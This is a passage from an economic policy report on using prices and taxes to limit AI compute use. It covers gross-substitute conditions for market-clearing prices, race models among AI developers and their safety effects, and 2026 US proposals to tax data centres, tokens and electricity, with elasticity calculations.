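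The gap disappears if developers can split their blocks. Suppose the first developer could run half a block in each period and get half the value, and the second could also split its work between the periods. At a price of 1.5 in each period, the first developer breaks even on any amount and the second wants one block in total. If each developer uses half a block in each period, total use meets the target exactly.

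Needing several resources together is therefore a problem for pricing only when compute is indivisible. Senders in a data network also need several resources together, because they need every link along their route. Harks shows that, unless P = NP, a network that sends data in whole packets can have no suitable prices even with only two senders.

### Gross substitutes

This kind of failure can't happen when resources are *gross substitutes* for developers, meaning that raising the prices of some resources never makes a developer want less of the others. The second developer in the two-period example meets this condition, because a higher price in one period can only push it towards the other period. The first developer doesn't meet it. At a price of 1 in each period, it uses compute in both, but if the price in the first period rises to 2.5, it stops using compute in the second period too,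 even though the price there hasn't changed.

*Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) studies firms that hire workers at negotiated salaries. It proves that the market has an equilibrium if workers are gross substitutes for every firm. If we replace workers with periods and firms with developers, the result guarantees that some prices weakly enforce a target of one block per period.

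The gross substitutes condition is closely related to polymatroids. In the three-period example, each developer picks the two cheapest periods, so a price rise in one can only make it switch to another. *A Note on Kelso and Crawford's Gross Substitutes Condition* proves that the condition is equivalent to a form of concavity for whole units. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015) explains that a developer can therefore find its best choice by adding, dropping or swapping one block at a time, because if no such change helps, no better choice exists. A developer that needs two periods together could get stuck, because at a price of 1 in each period it would lose 1 by adding a single block but gain 1 by adding both.

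*The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020) notes that suitable prices may not exist if just one participant doesn't regard the resources as substitutes.

However, equilibrium prices can exist even without gross substitutes, which is only a sufficient condition. *Understanding Preferences* (Baldwin and Klemperer, 2019) classifies participants by how their demand responds to prices and identifies which classes guarantee an equilibrium. It finds that more of these classes involve only *complements* (resources that participants want together) than only substitutes.

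Jagadeesan and Teytelboym explain the pattern by whether all developers regard the resources in the same way. With two resources, prices always exist if every developer regards them as complements, or if every developer regards them as substitutes. The problem in the two-period example arises because one developer regards them as complements and the other as substitutes.

*Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 1997) showed that with three or more resources, complements alone can prevent any set of prices from clearing the market. Suppose three developers each want a different pair of three periods, each pair is worth 4 to the developer who wants it, and each period has room for one block. Only one developer can get its pair, which leaves the third period unused, so its price must be zero. The other two developers then stay out only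 if each period in the winner's pair costs at least 4, but the winner won't pay 8 for a pair worth 4.

Jagadeesan and Teytelboym explain that such failures occur because the periods can act as substitutes in some trades and complements in others. This inconsistency is hidden, but it appears if the regulator sells the first two periods as a package, since a developer that wants only the second could then buy the package and resell the first.

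They also describe a pattern of complements that avoids the problem, in which the first and third resources are useful together only in combination with the second. For training runs that can't be interrupted, this means suitable hourly prices always exist if each developer needs one particular stretch of consecutive hours. Such prices may not exist if some developers can move their work to other hours, as the second developer could in the two-period example.

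### Which AI workloads can move?

The table applies these ideas to the main uses of AI compute. It is a judgement based on how developers organise the work. Settling the matter would require evidence on how they respond to prices that differ by site and hour.

| Workload | Across sites | Across hours |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Substitutes | Substitutes |
| Generating synthetic data | Substitutes | Substitutes |
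| Answering customers' requests | Mostly substitutes | Mostly independent |
| Training run at one site | Substitutes until the run begins | Substitutes if it can pause |
| Training run across several sites | Complements | Substitutes if it can pause |

Small experiments and data generation come closest to the polymatroid model. Each job needs a modest number of chips, and a developer with many such jobs can fill the cheapest sites and hours first. Sites outside the regulator's reach are also substitutes, so some of this work may move abroad to avoid the charge.

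Customers expect an answer within seconds, so developers can do little to move requests from the afternoon to the night. Demand in one hour therefore depends little on the price in another. Suitable prices can still be found, because gross substitutes requires only that a price rise elsewhere doesn't reduce demand. But a regulator that charges more at peak hours would mostly reduce the number of requests developers answer, instead of shifting them to other hours. Developers can usually send requests to another site, though, as long as the distance doesn't cause too much delay.

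Large training runs are the hardest case. Before a run begins, a developer might be willing to use any of several sites, but it needs a large block of chips at whichever one it picks. The sites are therefore substitutes, while the chips within each site are complements. If a run is spread over several sites, those sites become complements too, since a higher price at one could lead the developer to cancel the whole run. If other developers use the same sites interchangeably for experiments, the sites are complements for some developers and substitutes for others, and there may be no prices that meet a given target.

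A training run that saves its progress can pause when prices are high and resume later. This makes compute at different hours closer to substitutes, but pausing leaves chips idle and delays the model's release. A developer racing to meet a launch date may need nearly every hour, which would make the hours complements.

Most compute is probably in the more flexible categories, since developers use far more of it for experiments and serving customers than for final training runs. Small jobs that are independent of one another can fill gaps that a developer's large runs leave at each site.

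Adding targets weakens the guarantee that the load stays close to them. Under the Shapley–Folkman theorem, at most one developer per resource is mixing, so the load stays close to a single target. Hourly targets at 10 sites create 240 resources a day, far more than there are large developers, so the theorem would allow all of them to mix. A regulator that needs to protect a few overloaded grids would therefore do better to set separate targets only for those places and hours, and to use a single price for the rest.

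## Does a price still work when developers are racing each other?

So far, this report has assumed that the value of compute to a developer depends only on how much that developer uses. In a race, it also depends on what rivals do. If one company doubles its research compute, another may gain more from adding compute too, because it would lose customers if it fell behind. A price therefore affects each developer through its own bill and by changing how much compute its rivals plan to use.

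### How a race changes the response to a price

Suppose there are two developers, and developer i chooses x_i to make

x_i(a − λ + c·x_j) − x_i²/2

as large as possible, where x_j is its rival's compute. With c = 0, this is the familiar value curve ax − x²/2 less the charge. With a positive c, each unit the rival uses makes developer i's own compute worth c more per unit. Its best choice is

x_i = a − λ + c·x_j.

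The table compares the loads with no rivalry and with c = 0.5, when a is 10.

| Price λ | Load if c = 0 | Load if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 0.5, the load falls by 4 for each unit of price instead of 2. When the price rises by 1, each developer first cuts its usage by 1. Each then responds to its rival's cut by cutting another 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, for a total cut of 2 each. Each adjustment is half the size of the one before, so the adjustments shrink toward zero and there is only one equilibrium at each price.

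The race also doubles the load the regulator starts with, so a price of 4 cuts the load by 40 percent with or without the race. Reducing the load to 12 takes a price of 7 with the race, rather than 4 without it, and a given error in the price changes the load by twice as much when developers are racing.

The charge is much less effective if only one developer pays it. Raising that developer's price by 1 makes it cut 1.33 units and its rival cut 0.67, for a total of 2 instead of the 4 they would cut if both paid. Gan finds a similar weakness in voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, three labs race through a dangerous period of AI development, each using half its compute for capability research. If one lab cuts its research share to the level that would be best for all three together, the others cut theirs only to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the reduction in catastrophe risk that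 a common rule would.

More rivals make the chain of reactions stronger. With n identical developers, the reactions die out only if c(n − 1) is less than 1. With five developers and c = 0.2, the load falls by 25 per unit of price, compared with 5 if they ignored one another. At c = 0.25, the reactions no longer die out.

### One price, three totals

Now suppose the two developers react more strongly, with c = 1.5, and each has a capacity of 10 units. With a = 10 and a price of 12, a − λ is −2, so compute isn't worth buying for a developer whose rival has none. There are three equilibria:

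- Both use nothing, for a load of 0.
- Both use 4 units, for a load of 8, because −2 + 1.5 × 4 = 4.
- Both use all 10 units, for a load of 20. Each would like 13 but has no room for more.

The same thing happens at every price between 10 and 15.

| Price λ | Possible loads |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20 |
| 11 | 0, 4 or 20 |
| 12 | 0, 8 or 20 |
| 14 | 0, 16 or 20 |
| 16 | 0 |

This differs from a tie at a critical price, which a slightly different price would break. Here each developer has a single best choice given what the other does, so a load of 8 passes the test for unique enforceability. But that test is adequate only when developers don't react to one another. In a race, the regulator also needs to know that the price has no other equilibrium.

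The middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. If one developer uses 5 units instead of 4, the other wants 5.5, the first then wants 6.25, and both end up at 10. If one uses 3, both keep cutting until they reach zero. The middle equilibrium's load also rises with the price, so a regulator that raised the price to reduce the load would move the equilibrium up instead.

A regulator that posts a price of 12 to get a load of 8 will therefore probably get 0 or 20, depending on where the developers start. If there was no charge before, the load starts at 20 and stays there until the price passes 15, then collapses to 0. It stays at 0 until the price falls below 10. A regulator that wanted to end a race could charge 16 for a while and then lower the price to 11. But no single price would reliably hold the load between 0 and 20.

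The load goes to the extremes of 0 or 20 because the formula is simple. If developers had customers to serve regardless of what their rivals did, the load would fall to a modest level instead of zero, but the same price could still produce either a low or a high load.

### Racing at a loss

In the formula, a developer gains when its rival uses more compute, which is odd for a race. Subtracting k·x_j from developer i's payoff corrects this by making it lose k for each unit that rival j uses. Developer i can't control that loss, so its choices and the loads above stay the same.

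Racing changes whether the developers would welcome a charge. With c = 0.5, a = 10 and k = 12, each developer uses 20 units without a charge and ends up with −40. Neither stops, because a developer that stopped while its rival used 20 would end up with −240. At a price of 7, each uses 6 units and has −12 before paying the charge of 42. Both are 28 better off than without the charge if the regulator returns the 42 to each developer regardless of usage, but 14 worse off if it keeps the money.

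*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same predicament in a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because shared constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

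Losses of this kind also weaken the case for a uniform price. Without them, any uniform price that reaches the target also puts the compute to its most valuable use. But if one developer's compute harms its rivals more than another's does, moving some compute from the first developer to the second would raise total value, and a uniform price gives them no incentive to make that change.

### When a rival's compute discourages one's own

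Rivals can also reduce what a developer gains from compute, for example by taking its customers. The formula's c is then negative. With c = −0.5, the load falls by only 1.33 per unit of price, because each developer's cutback increases what the other gains from compute. If only one developer pays the charge, its rival's use rises by half as much as its own falls.

A strongly negative c again gives several equilibria, but they differ mainly in who uses the compute. With c = −1.5, a = 10 and a price of 4, either developer could use 6 units while the other used none, or both could use 2.4. Total use is 6 units if only one developer uses compute and 4.8 if both do, so the regulator can roughly predict the total but not which developer will use more.

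In many contests, a rival's growth can lead a developer to use either more compute or less. Suppose two developers divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their compute, which costs 5 per unit including any charge. If one developer's rival grows from 2 units to 3, the developer's most profitable amount of compute rises from 4.3 units to 4.7, because it has a lead to defend. That amount falls from 4.6 units to 3.5 if the rival grows from 8 to 12, because catching up is no longer worth the cost.

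In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly from an even race, its rivals slow too if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each of the N labs would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, any prize is enough to make the rival slow. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

### A theorem about developers that affect one another

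Harks has a result for participants whose values depend on the total load, including their own contribution to it. It covers *monotone aggregative games*, which in terms of compute meet four conditions:

- A developer's value depends on its own plan and the loads, but not on which rivals create those loads.
- A higher load never makes a plan more valuable.
- The load on a resource doesn't matter to a plan that doesn't use it.
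- A developer uses the same amount of a resource in every plan that uses it at all.

Theorem 5.3 is then as follows.

**If prices enforce the targets u when every developer treats the loads as fixed at u, the same prices enforce u when developers take account of their own effect on the loads.**

The reasoning is the same as for developers choosing between busy periods. Moving to a new resource raises the load there above u, which can only make the move less attractive. The fourth condition ensures that the load doesn't change on any resource that both the old and new plans use.

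A race between developers breaks at least one of the conditions. If a developer that uses no compute still suffers when its rival gets ahead, then total compute use affects even a plan that uses none, which the conditions rule out. If it doesn't suffer, but its rivals' compute makes its own compute more valuable, then higher total use makes its plans more valuable, which the conditions also rule out.

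When rivals' compute does harm, as on a crowded power grid, the fourth condition is the obstacle. It allows a developer to decide whether to run a data centre of fixed size, but not how much compute to use there. Suppose two developers each get x_i(10 − λ − L/2) − x_i²/2, where x_i is the developer's own usage, λ is the price and L is their combined load. If they treat L as fixed, a price of 4 gives a load of 6. If they notice that their own usage raises L, they use less, and the same price gives a load of 4.8. A price of 2.5 can still enforce a target of 6.

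The theorem therefore suits a few fixed-size sites competing for electricity much better than it suits an AI race. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a target may be enforceable even where the theorem doesn't apply.

### What dearer compute does to safety

A regulator may care less about the load than about the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built an early race model in which compute has a price. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Its results are

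performance p = B·X_p^β and safety s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

A developer's chance of winning a fixed prize is its share of total performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so its chance of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and if one does, everyone loses the prize and suffers a further loss. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

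For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. A developer that halves its compute for both safety research and capability does less safety research, but it also has a less capable system to make safe. The second effect is larger when θ is greater than α/β.

The table shows their model's results for two identical developers when the price of compute doubles from 1 to 2. Both α and β are 0.5, A is 10, B is 1, and each developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. Only changes within a row are meaningful, because θ also affects the starting level of safety.

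| θ | Compute per developer | Share of compute for safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.131 → 0.065 | 61% → 65% | 73% → 71% |
| 1 | 0.104 → 0.052 | 52% → 52% | 83% → 83% |
| 1.5 | 0.093 → 0.047 | 40% → 37% | 89% → 90% |

In every row, doubling the price roughly halves compute but hardly changes the chance of disaster. The share of compute that goes to safety is also a poor guide to how dangerous the world is. It rises in the row where the world becomes more dangerous, because developers partly make up for lost safety, and falls in the row where it becomes safer.

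Jensen and colleagues also let the price differ between developers. A large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A small discount can make a disaster more likely. If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, giving it the discount is safer when θ is moderately high, but giving no discount is safest when θ is higher still. If developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the one that expects safety to be hard is safer when the disagreement is large, but can increase the risk when it is small.

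A uniform price rules out such discounts. The model also has limits as a guide to policy. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values instead of proving them. In the model, developers cannot enter or leave the race, so a charge can't drive anyone out. The model also treats the prize as fixed, although a more capable system would probably earn more. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which row of the table is closest to reality.

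More recent race models mostly vary developers' resources or rewards instead of the price of compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety. Dziuda says in the UChicago Harris account that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". A charge that left a few large developers with less compute, for example, might delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came.

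### Would racers slow down together or pay almost any price?

The case for a common charge is that winning a race depends on relative position. In Gan's model, only the differences between labs' arrival dates affect their chances of winning, so no lab's chances fall if all slow equally. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar race among financial traders, who each expand their computing power to get ahead of the others. They all choose the same growth rate, so none gets ahead, and all are worse off than if they had cooperated. The model has no tax, but a charge on growth would slow all the traders without changing their relative positions.

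A price can work well in the contest for a market worth 100. When both developers respond to the price, each spends 25 on compute whatever it costs. At a full cost of 5 per unit, each uses 5 units, wins half the market and keeps 25 after paying for compute. Doubling the cost to 10 halves each developer's use to 2.5 units, and each still keeps 25.

Even in the winner-take-most example, where developers split the market in proportion to the squares of their compute, the jump disappears once the rival also responds to the price. Each developer then uses 50 divided by the price and breaks even at any price, so total use falls smoothly as the price rises.

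The same arithmetic explains why a charge might seem to have no effect when the prize is growing. Developers in this contest together spend half the prize on compute, so if the prize doubles, the full cost of compute must also double to keep the load the same. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) proposed taxing AI to reduce what contestants stand to win. In the example, a tax that took half the prize would cut the load as much as doubling the full cost of compute, and the tax would grow automatically with the prize.

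Developers may gain an enormous amount by arriving sooner. With the numbers in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's expected payoff, before subtracting the added risk of catastrophe. For a lab that expects $1 trillion, that is $27.5 billion a month, whereas Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it just under $10 billion over the whole third quarter of 2026. The paper also cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. A developer that already wants more chips than it can get may not cut back at all in response to a small charge. In the example with c = 1.5, the developers use the same amount of compute at any price up to 15.

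A charge can also leave the decision to race untouched if it falls equally on leaders and followers. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a question of when to deploy a powerful system. As Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model, the leader pays a cost I, while the follower receives a share S of the value and pays nothing. If π is the chance that deployment is safe, going first pays once the system's value exceeds

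I/((1 − 2S)π).

Doubling the leader's cost doubles this threshold, which would delay deployment. But if the follower had to pay the same cost, that cost would cancel out of the comparison, as the shared harm of a catastrophe already does. A charge on compute that both need to compete would therefore not discourage either from going first, though it could still lead them to use less.

In *Power Couple?* (2026), competition makes AI developers more responsive to energy costs, whereas a dominant developer has stronger incentives to keep expanding. The paper models two developers that choose how capable to make their models and then what to charge customers. Unlike developers in the race models, who compete for a large prize that one of them will win, these two compete for customers, so competition shrinks their profits.

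Both views can therefore be right, depending on how strongly developers react to one another. A charge that covers all serious rivals slows them together if they react weakly, and each developer's cutback encourages the others to cut back further. If they react strongly, the charge may do nothing until it passes a threshold and then cut the load far below the target. Nobody has measured these reactions, and what developers say publicly about keeping up with rivals doesn't show how they would respond if those rivals slowed down. A regulator could learn more by raising a common charge in small steps, but even if the load barely changed at first, the next step could still cut it too far.

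## What would be charged, and how far would total compute fall?

The regulator in the model charges λ for each unit of compute. A real tax authority has to tax something it can count, and developers will cut back on whatever it counts, which may not be compute. It also has to set a rate. The usage and revenue taxes that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 would probably raise the cost of compute by a few percent at most, whereas halving total use might require doubling that cost.

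### What to count

The table compares five possible units. The last column lists ways to lower the tax bill without performing fewer operations.

| Unit | Who can measure it | How to pay less for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Developers; outsiders can only estimate | Under-report how efficiently the chips ran |
| H100-equivalent-hours | Data centre operators and inspectors | Hide chips, or favour types that the conversion rate undercounts |
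| Spending on compute | Accountants, when one company pays another | Own the chips, or buy from an affiliate at a low price |
| Tokens | Developers, who bill customers for them | Use more compute per token, or more for research |
| Electricity | Utilities | Buy more efficient chips, or generate power on site |

Electricity is the easiest to meter. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already collect the figures, though it is much harder to tell which electricity went to AI. They ask whether to count a search engine's electricity, since search results indirectly generate data for training models. This question matters only if the regulator wants to limit AI specifically, rather than all computing in large data centres.

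Electricity is also a loose proxy for compute. If a developer replaces its chips with ones that perform twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, it can double its operations and pay the same tax. That doesn't matter to a regulator protecting a power grid, but one trying to slow AI progress would have to raise the rate whenever chips improved. Faivre and Cen also consider a tax on reserved capacity, the power a data centre has booked rather than the power it draws. This would encourage steadier demand, but once a data centre has paid for its reservation, it has no reason to leave any chips idle.

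Spending on compute is easy to observe when OpenAI pays Microsoft, but Google runs its models on its own chips, so there is no payment to observe. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would tax data centres' receipts, addresses this by making the largest operators owe tax on at least a minimum amount. That amount would be calculated from part of the cost of a data centre's buildings and equipment, its yearly bills for rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The minimum might apply to any company with more than $25 billion in data centre assets. Most of these costs stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so for these companies the tax would work more like a charge on capacity than on use.

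H100-equivalent-hours seem the best compromise for a regulator with a target for total compute. An inspector can count the chips in a building, and the count doesn't depend on who owns them or what they are doing. The main weakness is the conversion rate between chip types, which the regulator would have to update with each new chip.

### Tokens or operations?

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing these sales. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. Irwin, Wu and Barez prefer this to a tax on floating-point operations, partly because of what happens when models become more efficient.

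Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer finds a way to generate them with half as many operations. The work displaces as much human labour as before, but a tax on operations would raise half as much revenue, while a tax on tokens would raise the same amount. Irwin and colleagues want to replace the tax revenue that governments lose when AI takes over people's jobs, so they count this loss of revenue from a tax on operations as a flaw.

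For a regulator with a target load, a tax on operations has an advantage over a tax on tokens because it gives the developer an extra reason to find ways to use less compute. Under a tax on tokens, the developer could even double the operations behind each token by switching to a larger model, and it would owe no more tax unless it raised its prices.

A token tax also misses a lot of compute. It applies when a developer sells the use of a model, so it doesn't directly charge for training and experiments, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses that use the model as an input, such as when one company provides a chatbot to another. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. These exemptions make sense for a consumption tax, but they leave much compute uncharged.

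Token counts are hard to verify too. The same sentence can become a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language. A developer could under-report its count, serve a cheaper model than the one it claims to use, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the counts against their own logs. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues describe the first two stages as unsolved problems, accept that a tax on operations may be easier to audit, and are open to combining the two taxes.

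The form of the rate also matters, because a 10 percent tax shrinks whenever tokens get cheaper, while a fixed amount per token does not. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. That is closer to a uniform price, although he gave no exact figure.

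### The American proposals of 2026

Senator Ron Wyden's tax on data centres began as the Democratic staff's paper in August. The Senate Finance Committee announced draft legislative text in October in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the token-tax bill from Representative Greg Casar and colleagues, as well as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) covers Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to tax electricity.

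| Sponsor | What the tax applies to | Rate | Status | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data centre operators' gross receipts | A "low single-digit" percentage | Draft text, October 2026 | Workers and communities that AI affects |
| Casar | The value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever yields more tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Introduced in the House, August 2026 | Creating jobs |
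| Salinas | Electricity used by data centres above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in the House, August 2026 | Public lands, housing, infrastructure |
| Sanders | Stock in large AI companies | 50%, once | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 | A public wealth fund |

According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), Virginia has already introduced the first American tax on data centres' electricity consumption, but kept the sales tax exemption for their equipment. The state therefore raises the cost of running chips while lowering the cost of installing them.

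None of these sponsors presents a tax as a way to reach a chosen amount of compute. Wyden's staff write that their proposals "will not end data center development" and describe the aim as raising revenue. Casar's bill does have a corrective purpose. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, argues that the tax would help offset the tax advantage companies get from automating a job. But the bill's tax rate depends on unemployment. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* explains that the 2 and 3 percent rates apply while a broad measure of unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and rise by formula above that. A legislature could tie the rate to total compute in the same way.

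*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products, automation and wealth. The list includes taxes on electricity, cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens, but not on operations or chip-hours. Ramzanali wants taxes to do more than raise revenue, for example by discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, but doesn't propose a limit on compute. The proposal closest to a quantity limit is a moratorium on building new data centres, which *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) contrasts with Wyden's plan. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want this moratorium, which would restrict new capacity without setting a limit on total compute.

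Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, complain that the debate "has jumped to 'which tax?'" before settling what lawmakers want to achieve and what a tax can do. Several of the proposed taxes would barely affect total compute, whatever their rate. A one-time tax on stock doesn't make another hour of computing more expensive. Nor does an ordinary tax on profits if the developer can deduct all its costs immediately, because the amount of compute that maximizes profit before the 21 percent tax also maximizes it afterward. Many critics of special AI taxes prefer to tax profits or capital gains for this reason. That is a good argument if the aim is revenue, but a regulator with a target for total compute needs a tax that changes how much developers use.

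### How strongly would developers respond?

Economists measure the response to a price with an *elasticity*, ε, which is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. The price, p, is everything the user pays for a unit of compute, including the supplier's rent and the regulator's charge. If ε is the same at every price, use is proportional to p^(−ε), so halving use requires multiplying p by 2^(1/ε).

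Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, close to the 2024 rate, and suppliers don't change their rents in response to the charge.

| Elasticity ε | Price multiple that halves use | Charge per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | $6.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | $0.83 |

The required charge varies by a factor of seven depending on ε, so the regulator needs at least a rough estimate of it. Irwin and colleagues leave the question of how sensitive AI-intensive companies are to the price of using models for future research. Meanwhile, there are several indirect ways to estimate how developers would respond.

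A developer with a fixed budget for compute has an elasticity of 1, because it can buy only half as much when the price doubles. A start-up living on its last funding round might be in this position, though the model doesn't cover this case because it has no budget limits. The contest for a fixed prize in the previous section also gives an elasticity of 1, because the two developers always spend half the prize on compute.

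Tadepalli uses a formula for research progress from Greenblatt that suggests a stronger response. If research labour is fixed, progress is proportional to R&D compute to the power of 0.45. If each unit of progress is worth a fixed amount of money, the marginal value of compute is proportional to compute to the power of −0.55. The developer buys compute until its marginal value equals the price, so its demand has an elasticity of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A 46 percent price rise would halve its R&D compute. But if the developer has a fixed research budget and can also adjust its staff, the formula implies that it spends 45 percent of the budget on compute at any price, which brings the elasticity back to 1.

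In the 19th century, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and its use spread. Some people expect the same of AI, and Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that a token tax would hold back this growth. If developers halve the compute each task needs, and so halve its cost, customers will want 2^ε times as many tasks, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total compute then changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1), so it rises only if ε is greater than 1. Anyone who expects Jevons's paradox to hold for AI should therefore also expect a charge to have a strong effect, because total use would halve before the price doubled.

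The average can hide large differences between uses. Suppose a developer divides its compute equally between research, with an elasticity of 1.5, and serving customers, with an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling the price would cut compute for research by 65 percent and compute for serving customers by 29 percent, so the total would fall by 47 percent. If the elasticities were reversed, the total would fall by the same amount, but most of the research would continue. A regulator that cares about the pace of AI progress would need to know which use is more elastic.

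Racing makes elasticities harder to measure. In the earlier example with c = 0.5, a developer cuts 1.33 units if it alone faces a price rise of 1, but each developer cuts 2 units if both face it. An estimate based on how one developer reacts when its own cloud provider raises prices would therefore understate the effect of a common charge by a third.

### What the proposed rates would do

Salinas's tax is small compared with the price of compute. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour adds 1.4 cents, or 0.7 percent, to the $2 price of renting it for an hour. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which corresponds to 176 terawatt-hours of taxed electricity.

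Wyden's tax could be somewhat larger. At a rate of 3 percent, an operator would have to raise its rents by 3.1 percent to receive as much after tax as before. The table shows how far use would fall if operators passed on the whole cost. It includes a 10 percent increase because, as Osmonbekov reports, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company would be willing to pay a token tax at that rate.

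| Rise in the user's price | Fall in use if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Salinas) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3.1% (a 3% tax on receipts) | 1.5% | 3% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.1% | 17% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

With an elasticity of 1, halving total use would take a tax of 50 percent on receipts or about $1.43 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which is 143 times Salinas's rate.

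Some critics expect a much bigger effect from Wyden's tax. In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute considers a $1 billion data centre with yearly revenue of $220 million and a pre-tax profit margin of 15 percent. A 3 percent tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where Michel puts existing taxes at 80 percent of profit, no profit would be left. Michel concludes that the tax could end the construction of new data centres. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the Tax Foundation and finds that a 4 percent tax on receipts can take 40 percent of a company's net income, or even 200 percent if its margins are very thin.

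These calculations hold rents fixed. If Michel's data centre raised its rents by 3.1 percent and kept its tenants, its revenue would be $226.8 million, the tax would be $6.8 million and its profit would be the same as before. If every operator faced the same tax, an initial halt in construction would make compute scarcer and push rents up until building was profitable again. So construction would slow until total compute was a few percent lower than it would otherwise have been, but it wouldn't stop permanently. Michel's prediction is more plausible where operators can't raise their rents, for example because their tenants can easily move to data centres that don't pay the tax.

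Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome, also of the Cato Institute, predicting that American data centres "will be built without all the subsidies" because demand is so strong. Wyden's staff make the same argument for ending the subsidies. If they are right, a small tax wouldn't stop construction either. Leddy reports that Gordon and Patel expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption but warn that it may raise too little to solve the government's debt problems. At the rates in these bills, a tax would probably slow adoption only slightly.

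### When compute is scarce

The calculations so far assume that suppliers pass the whole charge on to users. When compute is scarce, suppliers may have to absorb it instead.

In this version of the earlier example, the three developers' value curves show what compute is worth before they pay any rent. At a full price of p per unit, they want 24 − 3p units in total, for p up to 6. Suppose only 12 units exist and each costs its owner 1 to run. Without a charge, competition among users pushes the rent up to 4, where demand equals 12. Owners keep 3 per unit after running costs. Economists call this 3 a *scarcity rent* because it exists only while users would want more compute than exists if the price just covered the running cost.

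| Charge | Price users pay | Owners keep, after running costs | Load | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
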